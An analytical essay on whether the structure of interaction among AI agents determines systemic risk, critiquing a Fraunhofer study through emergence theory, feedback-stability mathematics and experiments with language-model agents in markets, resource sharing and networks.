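# Does the form of interaction between AI agents determine systemic risk?

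## What do interaction structure, emergence and systemic risk mean?

An AI agent is a program that perceives its surroundings and acts towards a goal with some independence. The term now usually means a program that runs on a large language model and can use tools such as a web browser or a trading account. Agents increasingly work among other agents. A company may split one job between several of them, and agents with different owners interact in markets and on websites. A group of agents can do things that none of its members would do alone. If the group controls something many people depend on, such as the electricity supply, any damage can spread far beyond the agents' owners. Researchers call that danger systemic risk.

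In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) link systemic risk to the form of interaction between AI agents. They claim that a group of agents stays steady when their reactions balance one another, but usually does harm when their reactions only reinforce one another. They add that whether the form of interaction contributes to a system's risk "depends probably on the domain", on the agents and on their task, but do not elaborate. Some of the terms needed to test this claim have misleading everyday meanings.

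### Agents and their interactions

Darius and colleagues use "agent" broadly, for anything from a heating controller to the software that drives a car. A heating controller is deterministic because the same reading always produces the same action. An agent that runs on a language model is probabilistic, meaning nobody can be certain what it will do next.

A multi-agent system is several agents that affect one another through messages or a shared environment. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write such a system as S = (A, E, C, Ω), where A is the set of agents, E the environment they share, C the pattern of communication between them and Ω the policy that organises their work. The formula suits a team built by one developer. Trading agents from rival firms also form a multi-agent system because they share E, but they have no common Ω and often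 no C.

Darius and colleagues classify interactions between agents by what passes between them. An agent may inform another, or delegate a task to it, and expect nothing back. Two agents may communicate, so that each responds to the other. Or agents may coordinate through a change in their environment, as cars do at a traffic light. Prices work this way too. When an agent buys a large amount of electricity, it pushes the price up, and every agent that reads the price adjusts its own plans. Message logs would not show this interaction, because the agents sent each other no messages.

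In *Types and Forms of Emergence*, the computer scientist Jochen Fromm calls this indirect interaction and gives the scent trails of ants as an example. He says it becomes strong when the changes in the environment last, or when the agents act at nearly the same moment, so that their separate effects multiply.

### Structure and topology, domain and task

The interaction structure of a system is who can influence whom, through which channel, how strongly, how fast and with what feedback. Topology is only the pattern of links, such as a chain, a hub, a hierarchy, or a net in which every agent can reach every other. *Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, represents topology as a graph, with agents as points and communication links as lines, and treats the timing and content of messages separately. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based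 Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) also includes the message graph as one item in a longer specification. The other items are decision authority, the timing of the agents' work, the method of combining their outputs, the stopping rule and failure handling.

Suppose two teams each have five agents that report to a coordinator. In the first team, the coordinator checks every report and sends faulty ones back. In the second, it pastes the reports together without reading them. A diagram of the links looks the same for both teams, but a mistake in one report would get past the coordinator only in the second team.

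A diagram doesn't show the strength or speed of interactions either. Coupling describes how quickly and directly a disturbance in one part of a system reaches another, and how much slack there is between them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) represents one aspect of coupling with a number, λ, which is the share of its peers' average behaviour that an agent adds to its own. λ is at least 0 and below 1. In a simple linear case, news pushes every agent by an amount s, and each agent then adds λ times the group's average move, m. The average must satisfy m = s + λm, so it settles at m = s/(1 − λ). With no change to the links, the group moves twice as far as the news alone would have pushed it when λ is 0.5, and ten times as far when λ is 0.9.

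Task and domain are also easy to confuse. The task is what the agents have to do jointly, such as splitting up a search, planning in sequence or sharing a resource. The domain is the part of the world in which they do it, with its own buffers, speeds and stakes. Suppose agents match supply to demand across a network, and a computer virus disables their controls. If the network carries electricity, the result can be a blackout, which Darius and colleagues describe as a nearly instantaneous collapse. A gas network, they point out, would still have gas in the pipes. The task is the same in both cases, but the harm differs because the gas network has a buffer that the electricity network lacks.

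Darius and colleagues conclude from cases like this that risk depends on the domain. The example supports the slightly narrower claim that the domain changes how much damage a given disturbance does. Because the virus comes from outside, the comparison doesn't show whether the domain also changes how agents react to one another.

### Feedback and weak emergence

Feedback occurs when an effect acts back on its own cause. In negative feedback, a deviation causes reactions that oppose it. A standard example is a thermostat, which turns the heating on when the room cools below the set temperature and off when the room is warm enough. In *Thinking in Systems*, Donella Meadows describes this as two competing balancing loops. The heating pulls the room towards the set temperature, heat loss through the walls pulls it towards the outside temperature, and the room settles where the two offset each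 other.

In positive feedback, a deviation causes reactions that enlarge it. In a bank run, for example, each withdrawal weakens the bank and gives the remaining depositors more reason to withdraw. On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to technology companies, announced that it had sold securities and planned to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* on the failure, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. The bank had total assets of about $211 billion in 2021. California's regulator closed it on 10 March.

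"Positive" and "negative" describe only the direction of the reaction, not whether its results are good. The run was positive feedback, and it ruined a bank. Negative feedback can also have bad results, as when a thermostat set to five degrees keeps a bedroom too cold.

In the chapter *Why Systems Surprise Us*, Meadows writes that "structure determines what behaviors are latent in the system". For example, Silicon Valley Bank relied heavily on uninsured deposits well before March 2023, so a run was possible long before one happened. It took rising interest rates, nervousness in the technology sector and an announcement to set it off. Someone who knows a system's structure may therefore know what it could do but not whether it will do it.

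Emergent behaviour is a pattern of the whole system that arises from interaction and belongs to no single agent. Darius and colleagues add that one cannot deduce it from the behaviour of the components, which can make it sound mysterious. *Weak Emergence*, by the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997), avoids the mystery by defining a large-scale state of a system as weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules that govern the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulating the interactions step by step.

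His illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A living cell dies if it has fewer than two living neighbours or more than three. A child can apply the rules. Yet a certain pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, spreads across the grid and throws off smaller moving patterns, and inspecting the five cells will not tell anyone whether it grows for ever. One has to run it. (It settles down after 1,103 steps.)

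Bedau insists that the need to simulate is a fact about the system, not a result of our ignorance. Even a being with unlimited computing power would have to simulate the system, though it would do so faster. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on *Emergent Properties* contrasts weak emergence with strong emergence, in which the whole has fundamentally new powers that its physical parts do not account for. Nothing about AI agents requires strong emergence.

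Probabilistic agents make the derivation harder. Bedau treats each chance event as another outside condition, so a single simulation of language-model agents yields only one of many possible histories. Darius and colleagues hold that emergent patterns require feedback, but that feedback alone does not guarantee them. Fromm divides weak emergence into stable and unstable forms according to its feedback, and the Fraunhofer claim builds on that division.

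### Systemic risk

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it meant the possible collapse of an entire market or financial system. Gerald Dwyer, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, searched an index of the economics literature and found no title that contained it before 1994. In the Atlanta Fed's *What Is Systemic Risk Anyway* (2009), he traced it to policy debates, where people often used it without a precise meaning. He tentatively favoured George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott's definition, which is the risk that an entire system breaks down, as opposed to some of its parts. He also quoted a more theoretical definition from Darryll Hendricks, who worked in the industry: the risk of a jump from one equilibrium to a much worse one, which several self-reinforcing feedbacks then make hard to reverse.

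Hendricks's definition of systemic risk includes positive feedback, which makes the claim that unstable interaction causes systemic risk partly true by definition. A fair test of that claim needs a definition that specifies the damage without specifying what mechanism causes it.

*Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which three international financial bodies, the IMF, BIS and FSB, wrote for the G20 governments after the financial crisis, defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that stems from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously hurt the rest of the economy. Under this definition, a fall in share prices that makes people poorer does not qualify unless it also disrupts a financial service.

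Darius and colleagues widen the idea beyond finance. They mean events in a socio-technical system, a combination of people and technology, that significantly impair the system or a large part of it, or that may seriously damage social values, assets or goods. This takes in sudden collapse, such as a blackout after a mistake in an AI-run grid. It also takes in slow erosion, for which their example is the growing polarisation of opinion on social media. The breadth has a price. Everyone can agree on when the lights went out, whereas nobody can put a date on polarisation, and what counts as damage to a social value is itself in dispute. The narrower financial definitions would miss such harms altogether, though, and agents already work in many places other than banks. (The European Union's AI Act has a legal definition of its own.)

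Most failures of agent teams fall far short of either standard. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one language model on American driving rules, under which cars move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The two models had the same goal, and either convention works if everyone follows it. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the same kind of model without the special training. The models are old now, and Hammond and colleagues expect better ones to coordinate better. This is still a failure of interaction, since neither model was at fault by the rules it had learned, but the only harm is a delay to one emergency vehicle.

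Failures of that size are common. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite failure rates between 41% and 87% for teams of language-model agents, from a 2025 analysis of coding, mathematics and general-purpose tasks. Failure in these tasks usually means a wrong answer or wasted computing. Darius and colleagues classify such cases as technical risks and reserve "systemic" for effects on the larger system, though they allow that a technical failure may cause those effects.

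Something then has to connect the team to the larger system. A chapter on finance, *Systemic Risk and the Financial System*, offers two models, "domino" and "tsunami", and both fit the ambulance example. In a domino sequence, the blocked junction backs traffic up into the next junction, and so on. In a tsunami, a manufacturer ships the wrong convention to every car in a city, and junctions jam across the city on the same morning although no car has passed anything to another. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* treats heavy dependence on a common factor, a monoculture, as the source of risk that an operator cannot spread by running more agents. The international report makes a similar point about banks, which can matter collectively even when each is small because they get into distress at the same time.

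A failure that spreads may still stop short of disaster if something else can take over the lost service or if somebody intervenes. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the American authorities feared that panic among its depositors would spread to other banks, and on 12 March the Federal Reserve set up a programme to lend to them. By 19 April the programme had about $74 billion in outstanding loans, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The loans added negative feedback to the system during the crisis, and we can't observe what would have happened without them. Timing also matters. The IMF, BIS and FSB warn that in a weak economy the failure of a fairly unimportant institution can trigger a general loss of confidence, while the same failure might not do so in a good year.

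The Fraunhofer claim thus combines two propositions that need separate evidence. The first is that the interaction structure determines whether the agents' joint behaviour settles or runs away. The second is that behaviour that runs away harms the larger system, while behaviour that settles leaves it safe. Whether either proposition holds could depend on the task and the domain. Confirming the first would be of little use to a regulator if the second turned out to depend on conditions such as how much gas is in the pipes.

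## Where does the claim that unstable emergence causes harm come from?

The claim draws on two works. In 2005 Fromm sorted emergent behaviour into types according to the feedback behind it. In 2025 Darius and colleagues applied these types to AI agents and added a claim Fromm had not made, that the unstable type usually has bad effects. The two works also differ on which systems count as stable, so a system that looks safe under one definition may look dangerous under the other.

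### Fromm's four types

Fromm wrote for people who build systems out of many agents. He wanted engineers to know the forms emergence can take, including undesirable ones such as unforeseen faults in software and hardware. He thought grammars, formal languages and mathematics were unsuited to the task, so he offered a classification, which he called a first step and not a comprehensive theory. It sorts cases by how cause and effect run between the parts of a system and the whole.

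In type I, the whole does not act back on its parts. A clock is a typical example of type Ia. Each gear has a fixed role and turns in the same way whatever time the clock shows. The designer intends the result and can predict it, but the arrangement is brittle because one broken gear can stop the clock. Type Ib covers unintended patterns among many similar, loosely connected parts, such as the slope of a sand pile or an avalanche. One particle can knock the next, which knocks another, but the whole has no effect on them.

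In type II, the parts create a pattern and the pattern then influences the parts. Fish that swim near one another form a shoal, and the shoal changes where each fish swims. This is weak emergence in Bedau's sense, and Fromm divides it by whether the feedback is negative or positive. Negative feedback gives the stable form, type IIa. His examples include foraging ants, flocks of birds, Wikipedia and prices in a competitive market. Positive feedback gives the unstable form, type IIb, which includes stock-market bubbles, fads, sudden social unrest and the growth of slums. Imitation often drives this form. People buy a product because others have bought it, and if those others knew nothing about it either, a small accident at the start can grow into a craze.

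Type III systems have several feedbacks at once. In type IIIa, positive feedback works over a short distance or time and negative feedback over a longer one. A zebra's stripes can form this way. An activator promotes its own production nearby, but it also produces an inhibitor, which spreads faster and suppresses the activator further away. Fromm also puts real stock markets in this type. Rising prices attract buyers who expect further rises, until shares become so expensive that buyers hold back. The result is bubbles of all sizes. In type IIIb, a barrier blocks change until a shock removes it. His examples are the bursts of evolution that follow mass extinctions, and scientific revolutions.

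Type IV is strong emergence, and Fromm's main examples of it are life and culture. He wants to free the term of any suggestion of magic, and he supports it with a calculation. A chain of 100 amino acids can take 20^100 forms, which is about 10^130. He cites an estimate that all the matter in the universe has processed only about 10^120 bits of information so far. He concludes that the laws of particle physics cannot specify the forms of living things, even though living things break none of those laws.

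Each type is less predictable than the one before. Engineers can predict type I. Type II is predictable in principle but not in every detail, type III is often chaotic, and type IV is unpredictable even in principle.

This scheme does not define unstable emergence as harmful. Fromm calls drug addiction and inflation "(negative) examples" of positive feedback, which implies that other examples are not negative. He also lists the growth of high-tech regions such as Bangalore and Silicon Valley beside the growth of slums. Both involve positive feedback, since good firms attract more good firms to a region, and violence drives out the residents who might have kept a district safe.

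### From Fromm's types to 17 risks

The Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe commissioned the Fraunhofer study. In its call for tenders, ITAS asked how the systemic risks of interacting AI change with context, a question the study leaves open. ITAS noted that a company can switch off malfunctioning chatbots without much harm, whereas similar interactions in critical infrastructure might lead to a blackout.

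Darius and colleagues first exclude type IV emergence because they know of no multi-agent system that produces strong emergence. They also exclude type I because it covers either purely deterministic systems, such as a clock, or passive components, such as the water molecules in a wave.

Neither reason for excluding type I is entirely convincing. Deterministic parts can still produce feedback. The Game of Life is deterministic, yet Fromm puts it in type III. Similarly, a million heating controllers that all switch off when electricity becomes expensive are each deterministic, but together they change the price they react to. Type Ib has passive components, but it is also distinguished by how influence spreads, from neighbour to neighbour with no feedback from the whole. An error that one agent passes to the next along a chain spreads the same way, however active the agents are. Without type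 I, the scheme has no obvious place for a simple cascade. Darius and colleagues discuss cascading blackouts, but classify them as a catastrophic kind of type IIIb.

That leaves types II and III. The paper singles out type IIb as a potential source of systemic risk. For type III, it says only that judging whether the effects are risks or opportunities probably requires looking at the entire socio-technical system.

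To describe such systems, they devised a graphical notation called Agentology, which has two kinds of diagram. A structure diagram shows who interacts with whom, using different symbols for deterministic agents, probabilistic agents and humans, and a different line for each kind of interaction. It can also show what triggers the system and what effects it has. A process diagram shows the order of events, with the agents' actions at the bottom and the patterns of the whole system above them. Solid arrows show sequence and dashed arrows show feedback, which can be reinforcing or inhibiting.

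A structure diagram alone cannot show whether a system damps disturbances or amplifies them. That depends on the sign of the feedback, which belongs in the process diagram and which the person drawing it must already know. Users can record the strength or speed of an interaction only as a written note.

Darius and colleagues name 17 risks. Three come from the small examples they use to illustrate Fromm's types, six from a literature review, and eight from two imagined scenarios, one about a smart electricity grid and one about a welfare system. They then sort the risks into seven categories.

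| Category | Risks, with their origin |
|---|---|
| Communication | Inadequate communication (literature); observation sensitivity (literature); uncontrollable communication (grid) |
| Start-up | Initial signal propagation (welfare) |
| Limit | Collective quality deterioration (examples); strong coupling (literature); herding (grid); strategic misalignment (welfare) |
| Exit | Emergent distrust (welfare) |
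| Coalition-building | Echo chambers (examples); power imbalance (literature); tacit collusion (grid) |
| Resource management | Mismanagement of shared resources (literature); discriminatory resource allocation (welfare) |
| Complexification | Unpredictable evolution (examples); lack of system-level safety (literature); chaotic negative behaviour (grid) |

Observation sensitivity means that agents overreact to changes in each other's behaviour. In strategic misalignment, each agent adapts sensibly to a bad pattern and so strengthens it. Emergent distrust occurs when some agents stop trusting the rest and leave, which can make the system useless for everyone. The start-up and limit categories refer to timing. Initial signal propagation is the spread of an early mistake, while limit risks appear after a long time, when the system has settled into a harmful course. Complexification risks do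 no harm by themselves but make simpler risks larger.

Experiments by other researchers support five of the six risks from the literature. The study infers the sixth, strong coupling, from work on how norms spread among agents. For inadequate communication, Darius and colleagues cite Altmann and colleagues, who placed two agents in a simple grid world without letting them interact. The agents were supposed to collect items, but they chased each other when they should have split up to cover more ground. In another version, they blocked each other in a narrow passage. For the mismanagement of shared resources, the evidence comes from Piatti and colleagues, who tested whether groups of language-model agents could share a resource without exhausting it. Of 15 models, even the best had a survival rate below 54%. These models were of the GPT-4o generation, so the figure is weak evidence about current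 ones.

A third experiment, by Erisken and colleagues, bears directly on interaction. They found that a weighted sum of the answers of individual models did not predict how a group of those models would behave. Testing each agent alone would therefore not be enough to show that a group is safe. (Darius and colleagues used AI-generated summaries of papers for this part of the study, which they say they reviewed and validated.)

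The length of the list doesn't measure how dangerous unstable emergence is, because the list covers much more than that. Darius and colleagues clearly assign only three of the 17 risks (quality deterioration, herding and tacit collusion) to type IIb. They treat echo chambers as the unstable part of a type III system, and they don't assign a type to the six risks from the literature. Inadequate communication hardly fits the idea of runaway feedback, since the problem in Altmann's grid world was that the agents had too little contact.

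### The argument step by step

Darius and colleagues do not number their premises, but their reasoning amounts to this:

1. The interaction structure of a multi-agent system fixes the kind of feedback between the agents and the whole.
2. The kind of feedback fixes whether the emergent behaviour is stable.
3. Unstable emergent behaviour "usually leads to negative effects".
4. An interaction structure that produces unstable emergence is therefore a potential source of systemic risk.

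The "basic assumption" behind Agentology is close to premise 1. It holds that similar structures bring similar emergent effects and hence similar risks. The paper later weakens this, stating that nobody can predict the effect from the interaction structure alone, although the type of structure indicates what form of effect to expect. The two statements are compatible if structure only narrows the possibilities. For example, someone who sees traders copying one another might expect a runaway of some kind without knowing whether the price will soar or crash, or when.

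Premise 3 has the least support, although the conclusion depends on it. It does not come from Fromm. When Darius and colleagues introduce type IIb, their only example is a nuclear chain reaction, and they don't count how often unstable systems do harm. Their method didn't allow such a count because they decided at the outset to consider only negative events, which can show how harm happens but not how often. To support the word "usually", somebody would have to collect cases of unstable emergence regardless of outcome, including Silicon Valley as well as the slums, and count how many did harm.

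The step from premise 3 to the conclusion also depends on scale, since a negative effect is a systemic risk only if it can reach a large part of the system. The word "potential" removes the need to show this reach, but it also makes the conclusion weak, because almost any structure is a potential source of some systemic risk if it controls something important enough.

Darius and colleagues qualify their conclusion with a reservation about the domain, the agents and the task. Elsewhere in the study, they give two reasons for thinking that the domain matters. The first is that technology and structure vary between domains, and because emergent behaviour results from structure, the risks must vary too. If this were the only reason, an analyst who knew the structure could ignore the domain. The second reason, a comparison of electricity with gas, implies that the analyst would still need to consider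 the domain, because the gas left in the pipes would reduce the harm even if the two networks had the same structure.

The pandemic example from Darius and colleagues shows why the two reasons are hard to separate. They suggest that a new infectious disease spreading through air travel and a new computer virus spreading through a network may share an interaction structure that perhaps no other domain has. If so, the two should carry similar risks, but people can restore a computer from a backup and not a patient. Darius and colleagues say less about the task. They infer from Altmann's experiments that some tasks may require rich interaction, but they do not work out which tasks suit which structures.

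These reservations can easily get lost when others repeat the claim. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning*, a trade-press report on the study, locates "risk in the structure of the system". It presents grouping risks by interaction structure, rather than by type of application, as a way to reason about risk before failures occur. It does not mention that how much the form of interaction matters may depend on the domain and the task.

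Darius and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Agentology has a syntax but no semantics, so it has rules for drawing a diagram but none for calculating what the system in it will do. A circuit diagram has both, so an engineer can calculate the current from the voltage and the resistances. They also ran no experiments of their own. As far as they know, no welfare administration yet uses a multi-agent system, so they extrapolate from simpler automated systems such as SyRI, a Dutch programme for detecting welfare fraud. Although ITAS had asked how to prevent such risks, Darius and colleagues leave that to later research.

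### Two rules for stability

Premise 2 also has a problem, because its two sources define stable emergence differently. For Fromm, negative feedback produces the stable type IIa, positive feedback produces the unstable type IIb, and systems with both belong to type III. He notes that this fits David Eppstein's classification of cellular automata (grid worlds like the Game of Life), which also has a separate class for systems with both kinds of feedback.

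Darius and colleagues define the types of emergence by the information that passes between the agents and the whole. In their account, stable emergence usually occurs when both positive (reinforcing) and negative (inhibiting) information passes between them, so that the system reaches an equilibrium. Unstable emergence occurs when the information is only positive or only negative.

If a rumour drives up the price of grain, buyers purchase less, farmers bring more to market, and the price comes back down. These reactions oppose the price rise, and nothing amplifies it. This market is stable by Fromm's rule, and supply and demand is one of his examples of type IIa. But by the Fraunhofer rule, taken at face value, the same market is unstable, and therefore a potential source of systemic risk, because its feedback has only one sign.

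Now suppose speculators enter the market and buy whenever the price rises. Their buying pushes the price up further, until grain costs so much that other buyers stay away and the price falls. The market now has both positive and negative feedback, so it should be stable by the Fraunhofer rule, but by Fromm's it moves to type IIIa, where he expects bubbles. The two rules agree only if the speculators are alone in the market and nothing opposes the rise.

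| Grain market | Feedback | Fromm's rule | Fraunhofer rule at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary buyers and farmers | Negative | IIa, stable | IIb, unstable |
| The same market with speculators | Positive and negative | IIIa, bubbles | IIa, stable |
| Speculators alone | Positive | IIb, unstable | IIb, unstable |

A supervisor who used the Fraunhofer rule to screen markets would worry about the ordinary grain market and approve the one prone to bubbles. A thermostat would also fail the test because its feedback is purely negative.

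The Fraunhofer rule makes sense, however, if "positive information" refers to a single link in a loop instead of the whole loop. A link is positive if a rise in one quantity raises the next, and negative if it lowers the next. The sign of a loop is the product of the signs of its links. In the grain market, higher demand raises the price (+1) and a higher price lowers demand (−1), so the product is −1, which is negative feedback. Two positive links give +1, which is positive feedback, and so do two negative links. For example, if a welfare office's suspicion leads applicants' agents to disclose less, and having less information makes the office more suspicious, the loop has two negative links and the distrust grows.

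A loop between agents and the whole has at least two links, one from the agents to the whole and one back. If it has exactly two, the feedback is negative when their signs differ and positive when their signs match, as the Fraunhofer definition requires. On this reading, the definition agrees with Fromm's rule for any such loop considered alone.

Darius and colleagues do not make clear which reading they intend, but in their smart-grid scenario they follow Fromm. They describe traders who bet against the trend as a source of "dampening, negative feedback" and assign them to type IIa. They classify a market in which trend-followers, contrarians and manipulators trade together as type III and call it chaotic. Taken at face value, their general definition would instead put a mixture of reinforcing and dampening traders in the stable type.

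The confusion may go back to Fromm's paper. He describes stable emergence as a balance between the variety that individual agents create and the constraint that the group imposes on them. Ants, for instance, explore in every direction but are still bound to follow the colony's scent trails. A reader could mistake this for a balance between positive and negative feedback. Fromm also lists type II feedback at one point as "(a) positive or (b) negative", the reverse of the order in his detailed descriptions of types IIa and IIb.

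Such confusion is common in research on emergence. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, warn that the field has no agreed definition of the term and that even experts may use the same words to mean different things. For example, the meanings of "weak" and "strong" emergence vary between works.

Even with clear definitions, premise 2 does not always hold, because negative feedback can fail to produce stability. If a thermostat's sensor responds slowly, the heating stays on after the room is warm enough and stays off after it has become too cold. The temperature swings back and forth even though the feedback is negative throughout. Fromm notes in his conclusion that delayed feedback can produce chaotic behaviour. Whether a group of agents will settle therefore also depends on how strongly they react and how late.

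## When does interaction between agents become unstable?

According to Fromm's rule, stability depends only on the sign of the feedback. Simple mathematics shows how much the strength and timing of the reactions and the number of agents also matter. "Stable" here means only that the system returns to its balance after a small disturbance.

### One deviation

Suppose the price of some good has a balance, and let x be the distance of the actual price from it. Time passes in rounds. In the simplest rule, each round multiplies the deviation by a fixed factor g:

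x(t+1) = g·x(t)

After t rounds, the deviation is g^t times its starting value. It dies out if the absolute value of g is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The sign of g affects only whether the price stays on one side of its equilibrium or alternates between sides.

| g | Deviation in successive rounds | Course |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | Shrinks on one side |
| −0.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 | Swings and shrinks |
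| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3 | Grows on one side |
| −1.2 | 10, −12, 14.4, −17.3 | Swings and grows |

If nobody reacts to the price deviation, it stays as it is, and g is 1. Positive feedback raises g above 1, so the deviation keeps growing. Negative feedback opposes the deviation and brings g below 1, so g can be positive even when the feedback is negative. Moderate negative feedback shrinks the deviation, but very strong negative feedback pushes g below −1, and the price then swings ever more widely.

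### Many agents that react at the same moment

Now let N identical agents watch the price. Each one sees the deviation and trades so as to remove a share k of it. If all of them act in the same round on the same reading, they move the price by −Nk·x, and the rule becomes:

x(t+1) = (1 − Nk)·x(t)

The price settles only if Nk is between 0 and 2. Suppose k is 0.02, so each agent corrects 2% of the deviation. Forty agents correct 80% of it, so g is 0.2. A price that is 10 too high is 2 too high in the next round and 0.4 too high in the one after. But 110 agents correct 220% of the deviation, so g is −1.2. A price that is 10 too high becomes 12 too low, then 14.4 too high, and after ten rounds it is about 62 too high.

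Each of the 110 agents pushes the price towards its balance in every round, so the feedback is always negative, and a test of a single agent would find no fault. But the group becomes unstable above 100 agents, even if no agent changes its behaviour. The agents could also be household batteries on an electricity grid, with demand that rises and falls in step. Agents may not know how large their group is. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), agents decide whether to request a shared resource without knowing its capacity or the number of competitors.

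Changing when agents react can make the system stable again. Suppose each of the 110 agents tosses a coin in every round and reacts only if it lands heads. On average 55 agents react, so the average value of g is 1 − 55 × 0.02, or −0.1. In about 95% of rounds, between 45 and 65 agents react, which keeps g between 0.1 and −0.3, and the deviation disappears almost at once.

Taking turns also prevents overshooting, however many agents join. Each agent reads the price that the previous agent left and multiplies the deviation by 0.98, so about 11% of the deviation remains after all 110 have acted.

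The coin tosses help only because they are independent. Suppose instead that all 110 agents follow the same news feed, which prompts them to react in the same half of the rounds. The average value of g is still −0.1, because g is −1.2 when the agents react and 1 when they don't. But the deviation stays the same size when they don't react and grows by a fifth when they do, so after ten reactions it is about six times as large as at the start.

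Language-model agents may be closer to the news-feed case. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) tested how such agents share a resource with limited capacity and found correlated spikes in demand. The paper suggests that the agents read patterns into histories of only five to ten rounds, and that similar biases lead them to similar conclusions even when their prompts give them different personalities.

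In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, mixing models from different developers and individual learning both drove overload close to zero when the resource was abundant, but made overload worse when the resource was scarce.

### Late reactions

Delay lowers the limit on how strongly agents can safely react. Let K stand for their combined strength, Nk, and suppose they react to the deviation of d rounds ago:

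x(t+1) = x(t) − K·x(t−d)

*Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) uses this rule in a model of agent teams in which verifiers correct false claims only after the claims have had time to spread. The system is stable if K is positive and below 2·sin(π/(4d+2)).

| Delay in rounds | K must be below | Largest stable group if k = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 99 agents |
| 1 | 1 | 49 agents |
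| 2 | 0.618 | 30 agents |
| 5 | 0.285 | 14 agents |

The 40 agents that stabilized the price have a K of 0.8. They still stabilize it with a delay of one round, but not with a delay of two. With the two-round delay, if the price has been 10 too high for several rounds, the next deviations are 2, −6, −14, −15.6, −10.8, 0.4, 12.9 and 21.5. The agents keep selling after the price has fallen below its balance because they are reacting to earlier prices that were too high. The slow thermostat overshoots for the same reason. A team with slow verifiers can remain stable if they make smaller corrections, but it then takes longer to remove an error.

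Itkin tested the effect on groups of language-model agents that estimated the answers to eight numerical questions. A program outside the models calculated a correction of strength 0.5, and the agents' prompt included an instruction to follow it. This strength is far below the limit of 2 that applies without delay, but above the limit of 0.285 that applies with a delay of five rounds. With the delay, the estimates strayed to both sides of the true value in 96% to 100% of runs for five of the six models and in 58% for the sixth, compared with 0% to 4% without delay.

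The prompt told the agents what to do, so the experiment mainly shows that language models can transmit a delayed signal without damping it. It doesn't show that ordinary fact-checking follows the same rule. Itkin also compared immediate checking with checking delayed by five rounds on 400 factual questions. That study could not establish whether the delay made errors more or less variable, largely because the agents often declined to answer.

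### Equal strength, opposite sign

A market experiment comes closer to isolating the sign of the feedback. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) had six language-model agents forecast a price for 50 rounds. The average forecast determined the price, apart from a little random noise.

In one market, the price was (20/21)·(123 − f), where f is the forecast price. High forecasts lowered the price, as when farmers who expect high prices grow more and create a glut. In the other market, the price was (20/21)·(f + 3), so high forecasts raised it, as in speculation on shares. Both markets balance at a price of 60. If every agent forecasts the last price, each round multiplies the price's deviation from 60 by −20/21 in the first market and by 20/21 in the second. Both factors are about 0.95 in size, so both markets should settle, though slowly.

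A system with positive feedback can settle here because a deviation carries over from one round to the next only through the forecasts. In the earlier example, the deviation persisted even when nobody reacted, so any reinforcement made it grow.

GPT-4 agents that could see their own reasoning from the last three or five rounds settled in both markets. They took 10 to 15 rounds under negative feedback, and quickly reached a steady price slightly above 60 under positive feedback. Those that could see only their reasoning from the last round settled in neither market, although they had the same price history. GPT-3.5 agents' prices swung for about 25 rounds under negative feedback, sometimes more widely than before, and formed bubbles under positive feedback.

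The sign of the feedback affected behaviour, since both models followed trends only under positive feedback, but it did not alone determine whether the price settled. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ran these tests in early 2024, so the settling times are weak evidence about current models.

The dependence on memory is one sign that a language model's reactions don't have a fixed strength like k. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 agents on a circle. In each round, every agent read a description of where the others were and chose to move forward, move back or stay. Nobody told the agents to gather in one place.

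When GPT-5.4 mini agents received a short numerical summary of the others' positions, they gathered in all 12 runs in which they moved in the direction they chose. They never gathered when they received the same positions as a histogram. When each step was large, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents instead gathered in every run with histograms and in none with summaries.

Agents given a summary had slightly less information than agents given a histogram, because a summary leaves out some detail. But GPT agents chose differently even when the histograms they were given differed only in their labels. Knowing the links between these agents and the rules by which they moved would not have been enough to predict whether they would synchronise.

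Evenly spaced rounds are also a simplification. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, notes that such systems usually call a model infrequently and at irregular intervals. The delay may therefore vary from one reaction to the next.

### Two agents with opposed goals

Even two agents can disturb each other. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) studied two simple rule-based agents in a 5G mobile network with a simulated radio link. One agent gave a group of users more capacity when their connection became slow. The other saved energy by cutting the network's total capacity when some of it seemed idle. Each cut could slow the connection again, so the first agent would ask for more capacity.

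In this loop, a larger share for the users lowers the total, and a lower total leads to a larger share. Because both links are negative, the feedback is positive, even though each agent is trying to correct something. The agents also acted on old information, because a change took roughly seven seconds to show up in their readings. Natanzi and Tang argue that if the loop amplifies a deviation on each round trip, the delay produces lasting swings.

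In their test, total capacity varied by an average of 8.4 units after the start-up period, out of 51 units in the network. It varied by only 0.4 units when an arbiter checked each change before it took effect. They attribute the swings to interaction between the agents because total capacity stayed constant when only the first agent was running. But that agent could not change total capacity, so this result was certain in advance. Running the energy-saving agent alone would have been the informative comparison, but they did not do this.

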